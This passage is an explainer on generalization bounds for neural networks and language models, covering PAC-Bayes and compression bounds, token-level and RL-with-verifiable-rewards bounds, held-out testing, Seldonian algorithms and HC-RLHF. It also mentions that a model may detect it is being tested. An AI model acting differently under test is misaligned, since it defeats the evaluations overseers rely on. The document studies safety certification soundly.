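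The theorem also applies to a randomized network rather than the one that ordinary training produced. This network draws new weights from Q for every prediction, and the theorem bounds its average error over those draws. The 16% bound would still hold if 84% of the draws were perfect networks and the other 16% were wrong on every image. A majority vote over many draws is safer to reason about, because whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the draws are wrong. The vote's error is therefore at most twice the average, or 32%. Dziugaite and Roy checked that the original network was well inside the region that Q covers, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the original network is just as good.

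### Describing a network in fewer bits

A *compression bound* bases its prior on the length of each network's description. Suppose a coding scheme, fixed beforehand, describes each network by a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Then the values 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior. For a network with a description of b bits, the bound's complexity term is b·ln 2 nats, plus a small term for the length. To find b for a trained network with millions of weights, one can compress the network and count the bits.

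Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) did this with standard engineering tools in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. On the full ten-digit version of MNIST, they took a network with 431,000 weights, removed all but 1.5% of them and rounded the rest to 16 possible values. They also added random noise to the remaining weights before every prediction. The noise hardly affected accuracy, so the exact values couldn't matter much, and PAC-Bayes let them subtract some bits from the description length. The final description length was 6.23 KiB, or about 51,000 bits, and the error bound was 46%.

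The ImageNet experiment used a MobileNet, a network designed to be small enough for phones, compressed to an effective size of 350 KiB. It classified 65% of the training images correctly. The bound on its error was 96.5%, or 89% when any of five guesses could be right. Random guessing gives errors of 99.9% and 99.5%, so both bounds are barely informative. The compressed description takes more than 1.5 nats per training image, compared with 0.09 for the network in the worked example. The method still could not give informative bounds for better-known networks of the time, which had 61 million weights or more.

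Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, greatly shortened the descriptions. They didn't train all D weights freely. They restricted training to

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is here a fixed random matrix and w is a list of far fewer than D numbers. Only w needs a description, because the starting point and the matrix don't depend on the data. The program learned a small set of permitted values for the entries of w along with w itself, and used shorter codes for the more common values. Choosing how many entries w should have lets the description grow with the difficulty of the task. For MNIST, the best description took 0.38 KB, about 3,000 bits, and for ImageNet it took 46.3 KB.

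| Bound on error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed without data | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior learned from part of the data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

All these bounds have 95% confidence. Compression made a large difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only lowered the ImageNet bound by three points. The drop to 40.9% came from changing the prior. (Lotfi and several of the same colleagues adapted the compression method to language models a year later.)

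Compression also separates real labels from noise. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, any network that fitted them needed a description longer than the training data, and the error bound was 100%. Zhou and colleagues proved more generally that if a training method produces networks that do much better on their training data than on new data, those networks must take many bits to describe, on average. Such a network can be used to tell which examples it was trained on, and its weights must store the information needed to do this.

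This is better evidence about why deep networks work than the norm-based bounds offered, but it is incomplete. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds favour models with fewer weights, while in practice larger models tend to generalize better. The bounds also apply to the compressed network, and the original may agree with it on every training image but differ on new ones. Suzuki and colleagues proved that a compression bound can be extended to the original network. Their result describes how fast the gap between training and test error shrinks as data accumulate, but doesn't give a percentage bound for a network like the MobileNet. The cases they work out also assume that the layers' weight matrices are close to matrices of low rank.

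### Learning the prior from part of the data

The prior has to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to split the data in two, train the prior on one part, and compute the training error and the bound on the other. The m in the bound is then the size of the second part.

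Suppose a program trains a network on 30,000 of 55,000 images and centres the prior on it. The program then adjusts the network slightly using the remaining 25,000 images. The result has a divergence of 50 nats from the prior and an error of 2% on those 25,000 images. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.1%, close to the measured error because the prior is so close to the final network. According to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), a prior that uses some of the data can give an informative bound where even the best possible prior that doesn't use the data gives a vacuous one. A prior fixed in advance has to spread its probability over every network that some training set might produce, and the first 30,000 images make most of those networks implausible.

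Suppose the program in the example skips the adjustment and keeps the network it had after 30,000 images, again with an error of 2% on the other 25,000. The divergence is then zero, and the bound falls to 2.4%. This is an ordinary test on fresh images. The network learned only from the first 30,000, and the bound doesn't explain why what it learned generalizes.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that published bounds with learned priors are close to this extreme. They took the prior network without further training and applied Hoeffding's inequality to its error on the remaining images. The resulting bound was about as good as earlier data-dependent bounds, and sometimes better. Their compression results also support the argument. With priors fixed in advance, their compression method lowered the best bound for CIFAR-10 from 90% to 58%. With learned priors, it lowered the bound only from 16.7% to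 16.6%. If compressibility were responsible for the low bounds with learned priors, much better compression should have had a larger effect.

The objection is convincing if the aim is to explain generalization, but it doesn't make the bound less valid. An operator who wants to know how often a finished network errs can use the 40.9% bound for ImageNet just as well as if it had come from a fixed prior, and would have little use for the 93.5% bound. A plain test on held-out data is simpler for that purpose, though, so PAC-Bayes is worth using only if it makes better use of the data. A prior learned from a different task is an intermediate case. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. That bound gives some information about learning from the CIFAR-10 images, but none about what the network learned from ImageNet.

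### When two-sided uniform convergence fails

The basic bound for finite classes relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, the error rate on the data is close to the true one for every rule in the class at the same time. In the two-sided form, the measured rate can be neither much too low nor much too high. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this approach can fail even when the class is limited to the networks that a training method produces.

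Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few useful coordinates, which reveal the label, and D coordinates of pure noise, where D is much larger than the number of examples m. After one pass of gradient descent from zero, the classifier's weights are the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Multiply the output by the correct label, so that a positive score means a right answer. With the paper's choice of scales, the scores are:

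| Input | From the useful coordinates | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and nearly cancels out. If D is 1,024 times m, the noise's contribution has a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier errs on about one new example in 30,000. But if someone flips the sign of all the noise in the training set, the same classifier gets every example wrong.

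The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires the classifier's error on such a set to be close to its true error, but its error on the reversed set is 100% and its true error is almost zero. Leaving out a small fraction δ of all datasets, as the theory allows, doesn't help, because each classifier has its own bad dataset and the same datasets must be left out for every classifier. If the true errors are at most ε, no two-sided uniform convergence bound can be below 1 − ε.

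The researchers found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of these points wrong, although its error on new random points was small. They proved the claim for the linear classifier but have only experimental evidence for this network.

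The theorem doesn't rule out every useful bound. It doesn't cover bounds that are one-sided throughout their proofs, but it does cover the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for a single fixed network, because Nagarajan and Kolter show that these imply a two-sided bound in their examples. Explicit regularization might restore uniform convergence, and arguments based on the stability of the training method may not need uniform convergence at all. A modified model can also have a good bound. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a small bound, but the theorem rules out transferring that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compression and random weights gave informative bounds for deep networks because they remove this kind of fine detail.

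### When the bound sees only the data and the model

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether a single formula could closely estimate a trained model's true error from the model and its training set, for every training method and every source of data. They proved that no such formula exists when the class of models is rich compared with the amount of data.

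Suppose there are 10,000 images, the model class can label them in every possible way, and a model correctly labels the 5,000 images in the training set. The method that produced it might always return this same model, which happens to be right about every image, so its true error is 0. Or the labels might be random, and the method might have fitted the 5,000 training labels and guessed the rest. The model is then wrong on about half of the unseen images, so its true error is about 25%. A formula that uses only the training images, their labels and the model gives the same value in both cases, so it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

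The general theorem covers a class with VC dimension d and a training set of at most d/2 examples. The error of the estimate is at least about 1/8 for nearly half of the combinations of methods and data sources that the theorem considers.

The formula might do better if it also took the training method into account. Gastpar and colleagues prove that even then, in a sufficiently rich setting, a method that learns some tasks well must have other tasks on which no formula can estimate its error reliably. In one example with 11 possible labels, the method returns a function from a certain linear family whenever one fits the data. That function may be exactly right, but a function outside the family can fit the same examples, and if that is the true function, the returned one is wrong on 10 out of 11 inputs. No formula can be within 0.45 of the true error more than about 60% of the time, while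 guessing at random between the two possible error rates would succeed half the time.

These results don't invalidate any published bound. A formula can remain a valid upper limit by always returning a high value, but it will then be loose for some good models. A bound can still be tight for one particular network and dataset, or across a whole range of cases if its theorem makes assumptions about the data source or training method that exclude the trade-off. Held-out testing is exempt because it uses examples outside the training set. The researchers acknowledge that others may reasonably dispute whether their definition of a rich setting fits real networks, or whether a bound should have to be tight everywhere.

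### What researchers gave up for informative numbers

The changes to the model matter to anyone who wants to rely on the result. The 96.5% bound applies to the pruned MobileNet with noise in its weights, so an operator who deploys the original has no guarantee from this method, even if the original is more accurate. For small networks on easy tasks, the difference between the original and modified models may be minor. On ImageNet, the need for a short description restricted which networks researchers could use.

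The bounds can also be computed only after training. Nobody could have known in advance that the divergence would be 5,144 nats instead of 200,000. The 16.1% bound is a *certificate*, a number computed for one trained network, and another run or a new dataset needs another calculation. A regret theorem for the tabular cart, by contrast, holds before the cart moves, for every floor that satisfies its assumptions.

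Most importantly for safety, these bounds cover only average error on examples from the same source as the training data. A network can meet such a bound and still fail every time in a rare situation, such as when the cart is at the stairwell. The safe learners in constrained MDPs needed a limit on the possible cost of an untried action before they took it. A low average error on earlier pictures doesn't provide that limit for the picture the cart now sees. If the cart changes its policy, it will also see different pictures, so the bound may no longer apply.

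## What do the bounds for large language models cover?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given text, called the *context*. Developers usually train it to minimise *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, or 2.1 nats. The basic error bound doesn't apply directly to this loss, because the tokens of a text depend on each other and the loss has no upper limit. A model with billions of weights also takes far too many bits to describe. Researchers have worked around all three problems, but each workaround changes which model, loss and source of randomness the bound covers.

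### Whole documents as data points

Lotfi and colleagues used whole documents as data points, since documents can be independent draws from one source even though the words within each one are not. A document's loss is its average log loss per token. To limit this loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary then gets a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the limit is about 19 bits.

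A document can contain thousands of tokens but counts as only one example, so the model needs an extremely short description. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on a collection of web pages. They combined the random-matrix method they used for image networks with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices.

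| Measure | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss per token | 12.1 bits | 15.6 bits |
| Right token isn't the model's first choice | 96.4% | 99.99% |
| Right token isn't among its top 10 | 77.9% | 99.98% |
| Right token isn't among its top 100 | 58.3% | 99.8% |

These bounds are informative, but they apply to a compressed network that performs poorly. On documents kept out of training, it had a loss of 10.5 bits, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,500. It also often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained without compression had a loss of 4.35 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 20, but its bound was a vacuous 70.8 bits.

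Size alone did not loosen the bounds, which stayed near 12 bits for networks with up to 849 million weights. But when the researchers disrupted the text's structure by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on the model's top prediction became vacuous.

### Single tokens as data points

In 2024, Lotfi and several other researchers switched from bounds over documents to bounds over single tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea and improves on it. Each token in the training data has an actual loss and an expected loss given the text before it. The difference between the two has an expected value of zero, whatever the earlier text. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for such sequences, therefore limits the average difference without requiring independent tokens.

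A large training set has billions of tokens, so much milder compression is enough. One option is *quantization*, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) list Meta's LLaMA 2 among the models this line of work has covered, and point out that the bounds apply to altered versions of the models.

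The gap in a token-level bound depends on C, the size of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With Azuma's inequality, the main term is proportional to √(C/2). Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that takes into account how much the losses vary, which reduces the main term to one proportional to C. Their theorem is

$$\text{new loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+C\ln V+\sqrt{2C}+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\text{quantization gap}.$$

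The new loss is for a quantized model whose predictions include some random guessing, while the training loss is for the original model. Σ measures how widely the loss varies around the value expected under the model's own predictions, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues study models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. At three bits per parameter, C is then about 1/9 for a model of any size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their example works out as follows:

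| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description of the model, C ln V | 1.22 |
| Mixing in random guesses, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | 0.10 |
| Variation of the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss in such a case is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. The model typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 7 in training, and the theorem guarantees about 1 in 45. This model is much better than the one covered by the document-level bounds.

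The researchers computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at four bits per parameter and 99% confidence. They left out the largest model because it did not quantize properly. For the others, the bound improved with size. Larger models had a lower training loss, their losses varied less, and rounding their weights degraded them less.

The two largest terms in the gap do not shrink as long as every parameter takes four bits. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimated how much information a model learns in training. For each training token, they took the loss when the token first appeared in training, subtracted the finished model's loss, and added up the differences. This total grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. By extrapolation, it falls below the four-bit description at around 20 billion parameters, and beyond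 that size C shrinks as models grow. This is good evidence for the trend but not a proven bound, because the calculation treats the finished model's loss as the shortest possible description of the data, and a shorter one may exist.

### Contexts from the training data

Token-level bounds keep every context as it was in training. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The cart stopped at the top of the stairs". The bound covers how well the model would predict the word after "The cart stopped at the top of the" if that word were drawn again from the true distribution of human text. It averages this over all the passages in the training data.

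A new document contains passages that were not in the training data, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Text that the model generates is even further from what the theorem covers. After the first token, the model's context includes its own output, and after a few hundred tokens it may be in a context no human would have written. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that the quality of generated text may matter more than log loss on natural text. Log loss only measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, so a low loss doesn't show whether the model gives dangerous advice.

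### Why a small update is easier to bound

The complexity penalty in a compression bound covers only choices made after seeing the data. If developers fix a base model before seeing the data and then train a small update to it, the base model adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is.

Bringing the gap in the basic bound down to 10 percentage points takes about 35 independent examples for every bit of description. That is about 550 billion examples for a model with 4 billion weights at four bits each, and about 280,000 for an update of 8,000 bits.

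*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this approach to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer to a prompt and a program checks it, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average reward is the model's accuracy. Unlike the token-level results, this bound covers complete responses that the model generates itself.

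### The theorem for generated answers

Suppose there are m training prompts, the trained model writes n responses to each, and b is the number of bits needed to describe the update. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true accuracy}\;\ge\;\text{measured accuracy}-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+2\ln b+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The true accuracy is the probability that a new response to a new prompt from the same source is right. The measured accuracy depends partly on chance, both in which prompts were in the training set and in which tokens the model picked. The 1/√n term accounts for the choice of tokens. Generating more responses can make this term small, but only more prompts or a smaller update can reduce the rest.

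The random choice of tokens complicates the proof because the probabilities change with every update that training might have produced. Zhu and colleagues solve this with the *Gumbel-max* trick. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whose logarithms are −0.36 and −1.20. The trick adds a separate random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logarithm and picks the token with the larger sum. If the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, the sums are 0.14 and −0.40, so it picks the first token. If they are 0.1 and 1.2, it picks the second. The probability of picking the first token is exactly 0.7.

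All the randomness now comes from numbers that could have been drawn before training. Given those numbers, a response depends only on the prompt and the update, so the union bound over updates applies as it does for ordinary classifiers.

A simpler argument would also work when the responses are generated after training. For any given update, each prompt has a fixed average reward over all possible responses, and the basic bound applies to these averages. The generated responses are needed only to estimate them.

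### From teacher to one-kilobyte update

The theorem doesn't restrict how training finds the update, so a large model can explore as long as the final update is small. Zhu and colleagues train in three stages.

First, reinforcement learning produces a *teacher*, which is the base model with an ordinary LoRA update. A *student*, the same base model with a far smaller update, then learns from the teacher by *on-policy distillation*. The student writes responses, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. The student can adjust only 3,984 numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network, and each number scales a fixed random change to the weights. Finally, each number is rounded to one of five values.

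For mathematics, the list of rounded numbers takes 7,642 bits. The five permitted values take another 80 bits, and 4 bits record how many values were permitted. The total is 7,726 bits, which is less than a kilobyte, while the base model takes about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

The bound for mathematics is easy to recompute from the 456,285 prompts, the 64 responses per prompt and a δ of 0.05. The description contributes 7,726 × ln 2 = 5,355 to the numerator, and the other terms add 22. Dividing by twice the number of prompts gives 0.0059, whose square root is 0.077. Multiplying by 1 + 1/8 gives 0.086. The researchers measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the prompts, which adds 0.022. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 10.9 percentage points below the measured one.

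The same calculation for all four domains gives these gaps:

| Domain | Prompts | Update (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the reported range of 6 to 11 points. The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy, so under the theorem's assumptions, the training improved performance on new prompts.

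The gaps may be slightly too small. Zhu and colleagues tried ten settings for the number of permitted values and reported the best bound, but the extra 0.022 is valid only if nobody chose the update by looking at the 4,096 prompts. If they compared all ten versions on the same prompts, the gap should be about half a percentage point larger.

The students' updates were on average 14,796 times smaller than their teachers', and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. With updates as large as the teachers', the square root in the mathematics bound would be about 9 instead of 0.077, making the bound vacuous. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA update to the 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. On a 2-billion-parameter model, such an update gave bounds slightly above random guessing but below the model's accuracy before the update. When the researchers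 trained the small update directly by reinforcement learning instead of distilling it from a teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

A held-out bound would have been much tighter. Each run used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts (200 steps of 64 prompts), and a bound computed on 4,096 of the unused prompts would have had a gap of about 2 points. The compression bound is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that an update too small to store many answers can still produce a large improvement.

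### Could the base model have seen the prompts?

The base model adds nothing to the bound only if it doesn't depend on the prompts used to compute the bound. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from public datasets that, according to the dates in their references, appeared before Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's training data could therefore have included some of the prompts and answers, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

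Suppose the base model had memorised answers and got 60% of the training prompts right, but only 30% of new ones. An update that changes nothing takes almost no bits to encode, so the formula would falsely guarantee over 55% accuracy on new prompts. The proof fails because, once we know the base model, the training prompts are no longer typical draws from their source, but unusually easy ones for this model. Choosing a smaller δ wouldn't help, since δ bounds the failure probability only when the assumptions hold.

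The same problem could affect the improvement over the base model. Reinforcement learning might make a model better at recalling answers it has already seen, which would raise its accuracy on old prompts more than on new ones. The published bounds may still be correct, but their validity depends on a fact about Qwen's training data that can't be checked with the theorem. Using private data, or prompts written after the base model was finished, would remove this doubt. Private data would also fit the use Zhu and colleagues have in mind, in which organisations adapt open models to their own internal data.

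Prompts can also depend on each other. The dataset of database queries contains 2.5 million synthetic questions about 16,583 databases, about 153 for each. For an operator who wants to know how the model will do on new databases, the independent data points are arguably the databases rather than the questions. With m = 16,583, the part of the gap that depends on m rises from about 4 points to 46. Lotfi and colleagues faced the same choice between documents and tokens. In both cases, using the smaller unit gives a tighter bound but supports a narrower claim.

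The theorem applies to any bounded score, which is its most useful feature for safety. For example, a program that checks whether a response reveals a password could replace the program that checks the mathematics. The theorem would then bound the average rate of leaks on prompts like those in training, but not on prompts that an attacker writes to cause a leak.

### Prompts and sparse features

A plain-language instruction can be an even smaller update. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, kept Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for a good instruction for detecting hate speech. They used a language model's probabilities as the prior, so natural instructions took fewer bits to encode than strange ones. With a short description of the task as context, "Is this hate speech?" took only 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits.

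The bound on its error rate was 46.8% with 90% confidence, while a coin toss would give 50% and the measured test error was 11.2%. The bound is barely informative because there were so few labelled examples. As with Qwen, the calculation assumes that the frozen model is independent of the dataset, which was already public. Madras and colleagues also tried a prior built from instructions that had done well in an earlier search. This prior is valid only if that search used other examples.

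Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, measure complexity inside the model instead of in its weights. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Their bound charges for the choice of which dictionary features the model may use. At 70,000 evaluation sequences of 32 tokens each, it gives these results:

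| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing | Measured loss with the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 14.84 | 15.62 | 7.37 |
| Gemma-2B | 13.60 | 17.97 | 6.43 |

The theorem applies to a frozen language model and a frozen autoencoder, both evaluated on new data. It also assumes that a limited pool of features covers nearly all inputs. In the experiments, the pools contained about 98% or more of the dictionary, so the results are weak evidence that the models use a compact set of features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. For Gemma-2B, that would add only about 0.1 bits to the measured loss, while the theorem's term for choosing the pool adds 6.5 bits.

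### Bounds for the model that people actually use

Most of these results concern a compressed or specially trained model. Than and Phan aim to certify ordinary networks without changing them. They tested 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, some with over 600 million weights. Their method divides the possible inputs into 200 regions and counts how many training images fall into each. It then calculates a number from these counts and adds it to the network's training error.

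With the simplest division into regions, this number is 36.65 percentage points for every network. A better division, based on separate images, lowers it to about 26.5 points for most networks. For one large network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound is then 30.0%.

The theorem can't be correct as stated, because it allows the network to depend on the training images in any way. The network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%. Adding 36.65 points gives a bound of about 41%, but no network can predict new random labels among 1,000 categories with an error below 99.9%. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that still treats the training images as independent draws once the trained network is known. The argument works for a network chosen without these images, but simply testing that network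 on them would give a gap of about a tenth of a percentage point.

*Surrogate models* are a sounder way to certify an unmodified network. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second, simpler model that has a good error bound of its own. They then count how often the two models give different answers on fresh inputs. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

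$$\text{error of original}\;\le\;\text{error of surrogate}+\text{rate of disagreement}.$$

Each term on the right has its own high-probability upper bound. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so it takes less work than an ordinary test.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, a compressed surrogate had an error bound of 2.45%, and the resulting bound for the original was 3.45%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's bound was 20.2% and the original's was 35.1%, although the original's test error was 5.8%. The method can never give the original a better bound than the surrogate's, even if the original is much more accurate.

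Bazinet and colleagues also applied the method to two language models that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. They bounded a smooth loss that can't exceed 0.18.

| Model | Test loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.010 | 0.152 |

The maximum value of this loss suggests that it depends on how far the probability of the right label falls below 1. If so, a model that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.08, and by that standard the bound for GPT-2 is vacuous. However, the researchers also report error-rate bounds below 50% for both models.

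The same comparison can show whether a compressed model behaves like its original, even when neither has a useful error bound. On the reviews, rounding the weights to four bits changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points, with 99% confidence. Such a result can help extend bounds that apply only to a quantized model to the original, at least for tasks with a few possible answers. Two models that write long texts will almost never produce identical text, so counting disagreements would need a different definition of "the same answer".

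The inputs for the comparison must come from the same source as the task, and the original model must not have trained on them. The researchers could guarantee this for their own fine-tuning because they set aside 85% of the reviews beforehand. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't know what was in its training data, so they would have to collect new inputs.

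## How much safety can be certified by testing on fresh data?

A *held-out bound* uses only data that played no part in training or selecting the model. Because the model was fixed before this data arrived, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, with no union bound over the other models that training might have produced. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however many weights the model has. This is how Dziugaite and Roy could get a bound of about 3% from held-out images when their PAC-Bayes bounds were between 16% and 22%.

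What limits a held-out bound is the number of trials, and for rare failures that limit is severe.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}.$$

If p is 3/n or more, this probability is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

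Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. For the warehouse cart, at one run per minute, that is 5.7 years of testing. If people then use the system a billion times, that rate still produces about 1,000 failures. To show that a deployment of any size will produce at most one failure on average, testers need three times as many trials as there will be uses, so a billion uses require 3 billion trials.

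Higher confidence costs much less than a lower failure rate. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in twenty to one in a million raises the limit only from 3/n to 13.8/n. A few failures don't ruin a certificate either:

| Failures in n trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 17.0/n |

With Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 1.5 trillion trials to bring the gap between the measured and true error rates down to one in a million. A bound that uses the kl divergence, as the PAC-Bayes bounds do, is much tighter for error rates near zero. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) states the version for held-out data, in which kl(measured rate‖true rate) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. When the measured rate is zero, this bound gives the 3/n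 rule again.

To pass such a test reliably, a system has to be much safer than the certificate requires. With a true failure rate of one in 3 million, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. At one in 30 million, the chance is 90%.

The same scaling applies to more elaborate methods. In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a safety classifier and labelled test data to keep a system's outputs within constraints set by its user. They prove that the amount of test data needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate the user will accept.

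The 3/n rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they miss half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. The trials must also resemble real use, and they may not if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Choosing among candidates

Developers usually have several versions of a model and want to release the best one. If they test k versions on the same fresh data, the union bound raises the zero-failure limit to

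$$\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 versions the bound is 9.9/n, so choosing among them takes only about 3.3 times as much data as testing one. The compression bounds use the same reasoning with a far larger k, which is 2⁷⁷²⁶ for the mathematics update that Zhu and colleagues trained.

The developers must choose the k versions without looking at the test data. They may still build them one after another if the tester reveals only "pass" or "fail" and they stop at the first pass. Every earlier version failed, so the answers can't have affected which versions they built. But if the tester reveals the prompts that caused failures and the developers train on them, those prompts become training data and the next version needs new test prompts.

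### Algorithms that can return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed making this kind of guarantee a requirement on the learning algorithm itself. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. An algorithm a that receives random data D must then satisfy

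$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user doesn't need to know the value of g for any model, only how to recognise bad behaviour in data.

In the usual design, the algorithm splits its data in two, trains a candidate on one part, and uses the other to compute an upper confidence limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

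Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by predicting the grades of 43,303 university students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95% confidence. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

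The theorem counts "No solution found" as safe, much as the tabular learner is safe while it repeats its baseline. Somebody then has to decide what to run instead, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice. It also limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, which is different from the share of returned models that are unsafe. If a training method produces only unsafe candidates, the test at δ = 0.1 rejects at least 90% of them, but every model that passes is unsafe.

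### High-confidence RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models to behave as people want. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A variant called Safe RLHF collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. It trains a second network, the *cost model*, to score harm, and looks for the most helpful language model whose average cost is within a threshold. It does not guarantee that the trained language model meets the threshold.

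Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, turned this into a Seldonian algorithm, HC-RLHF. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the threshold, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test. For that test, the candidate responds to m reserved prompts, the cost model scores the responses, and the algorithm computes

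$$\text{average cost}+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, the added term is about 2% of s. The algorithm returns the model only if the sum is within the threshold.

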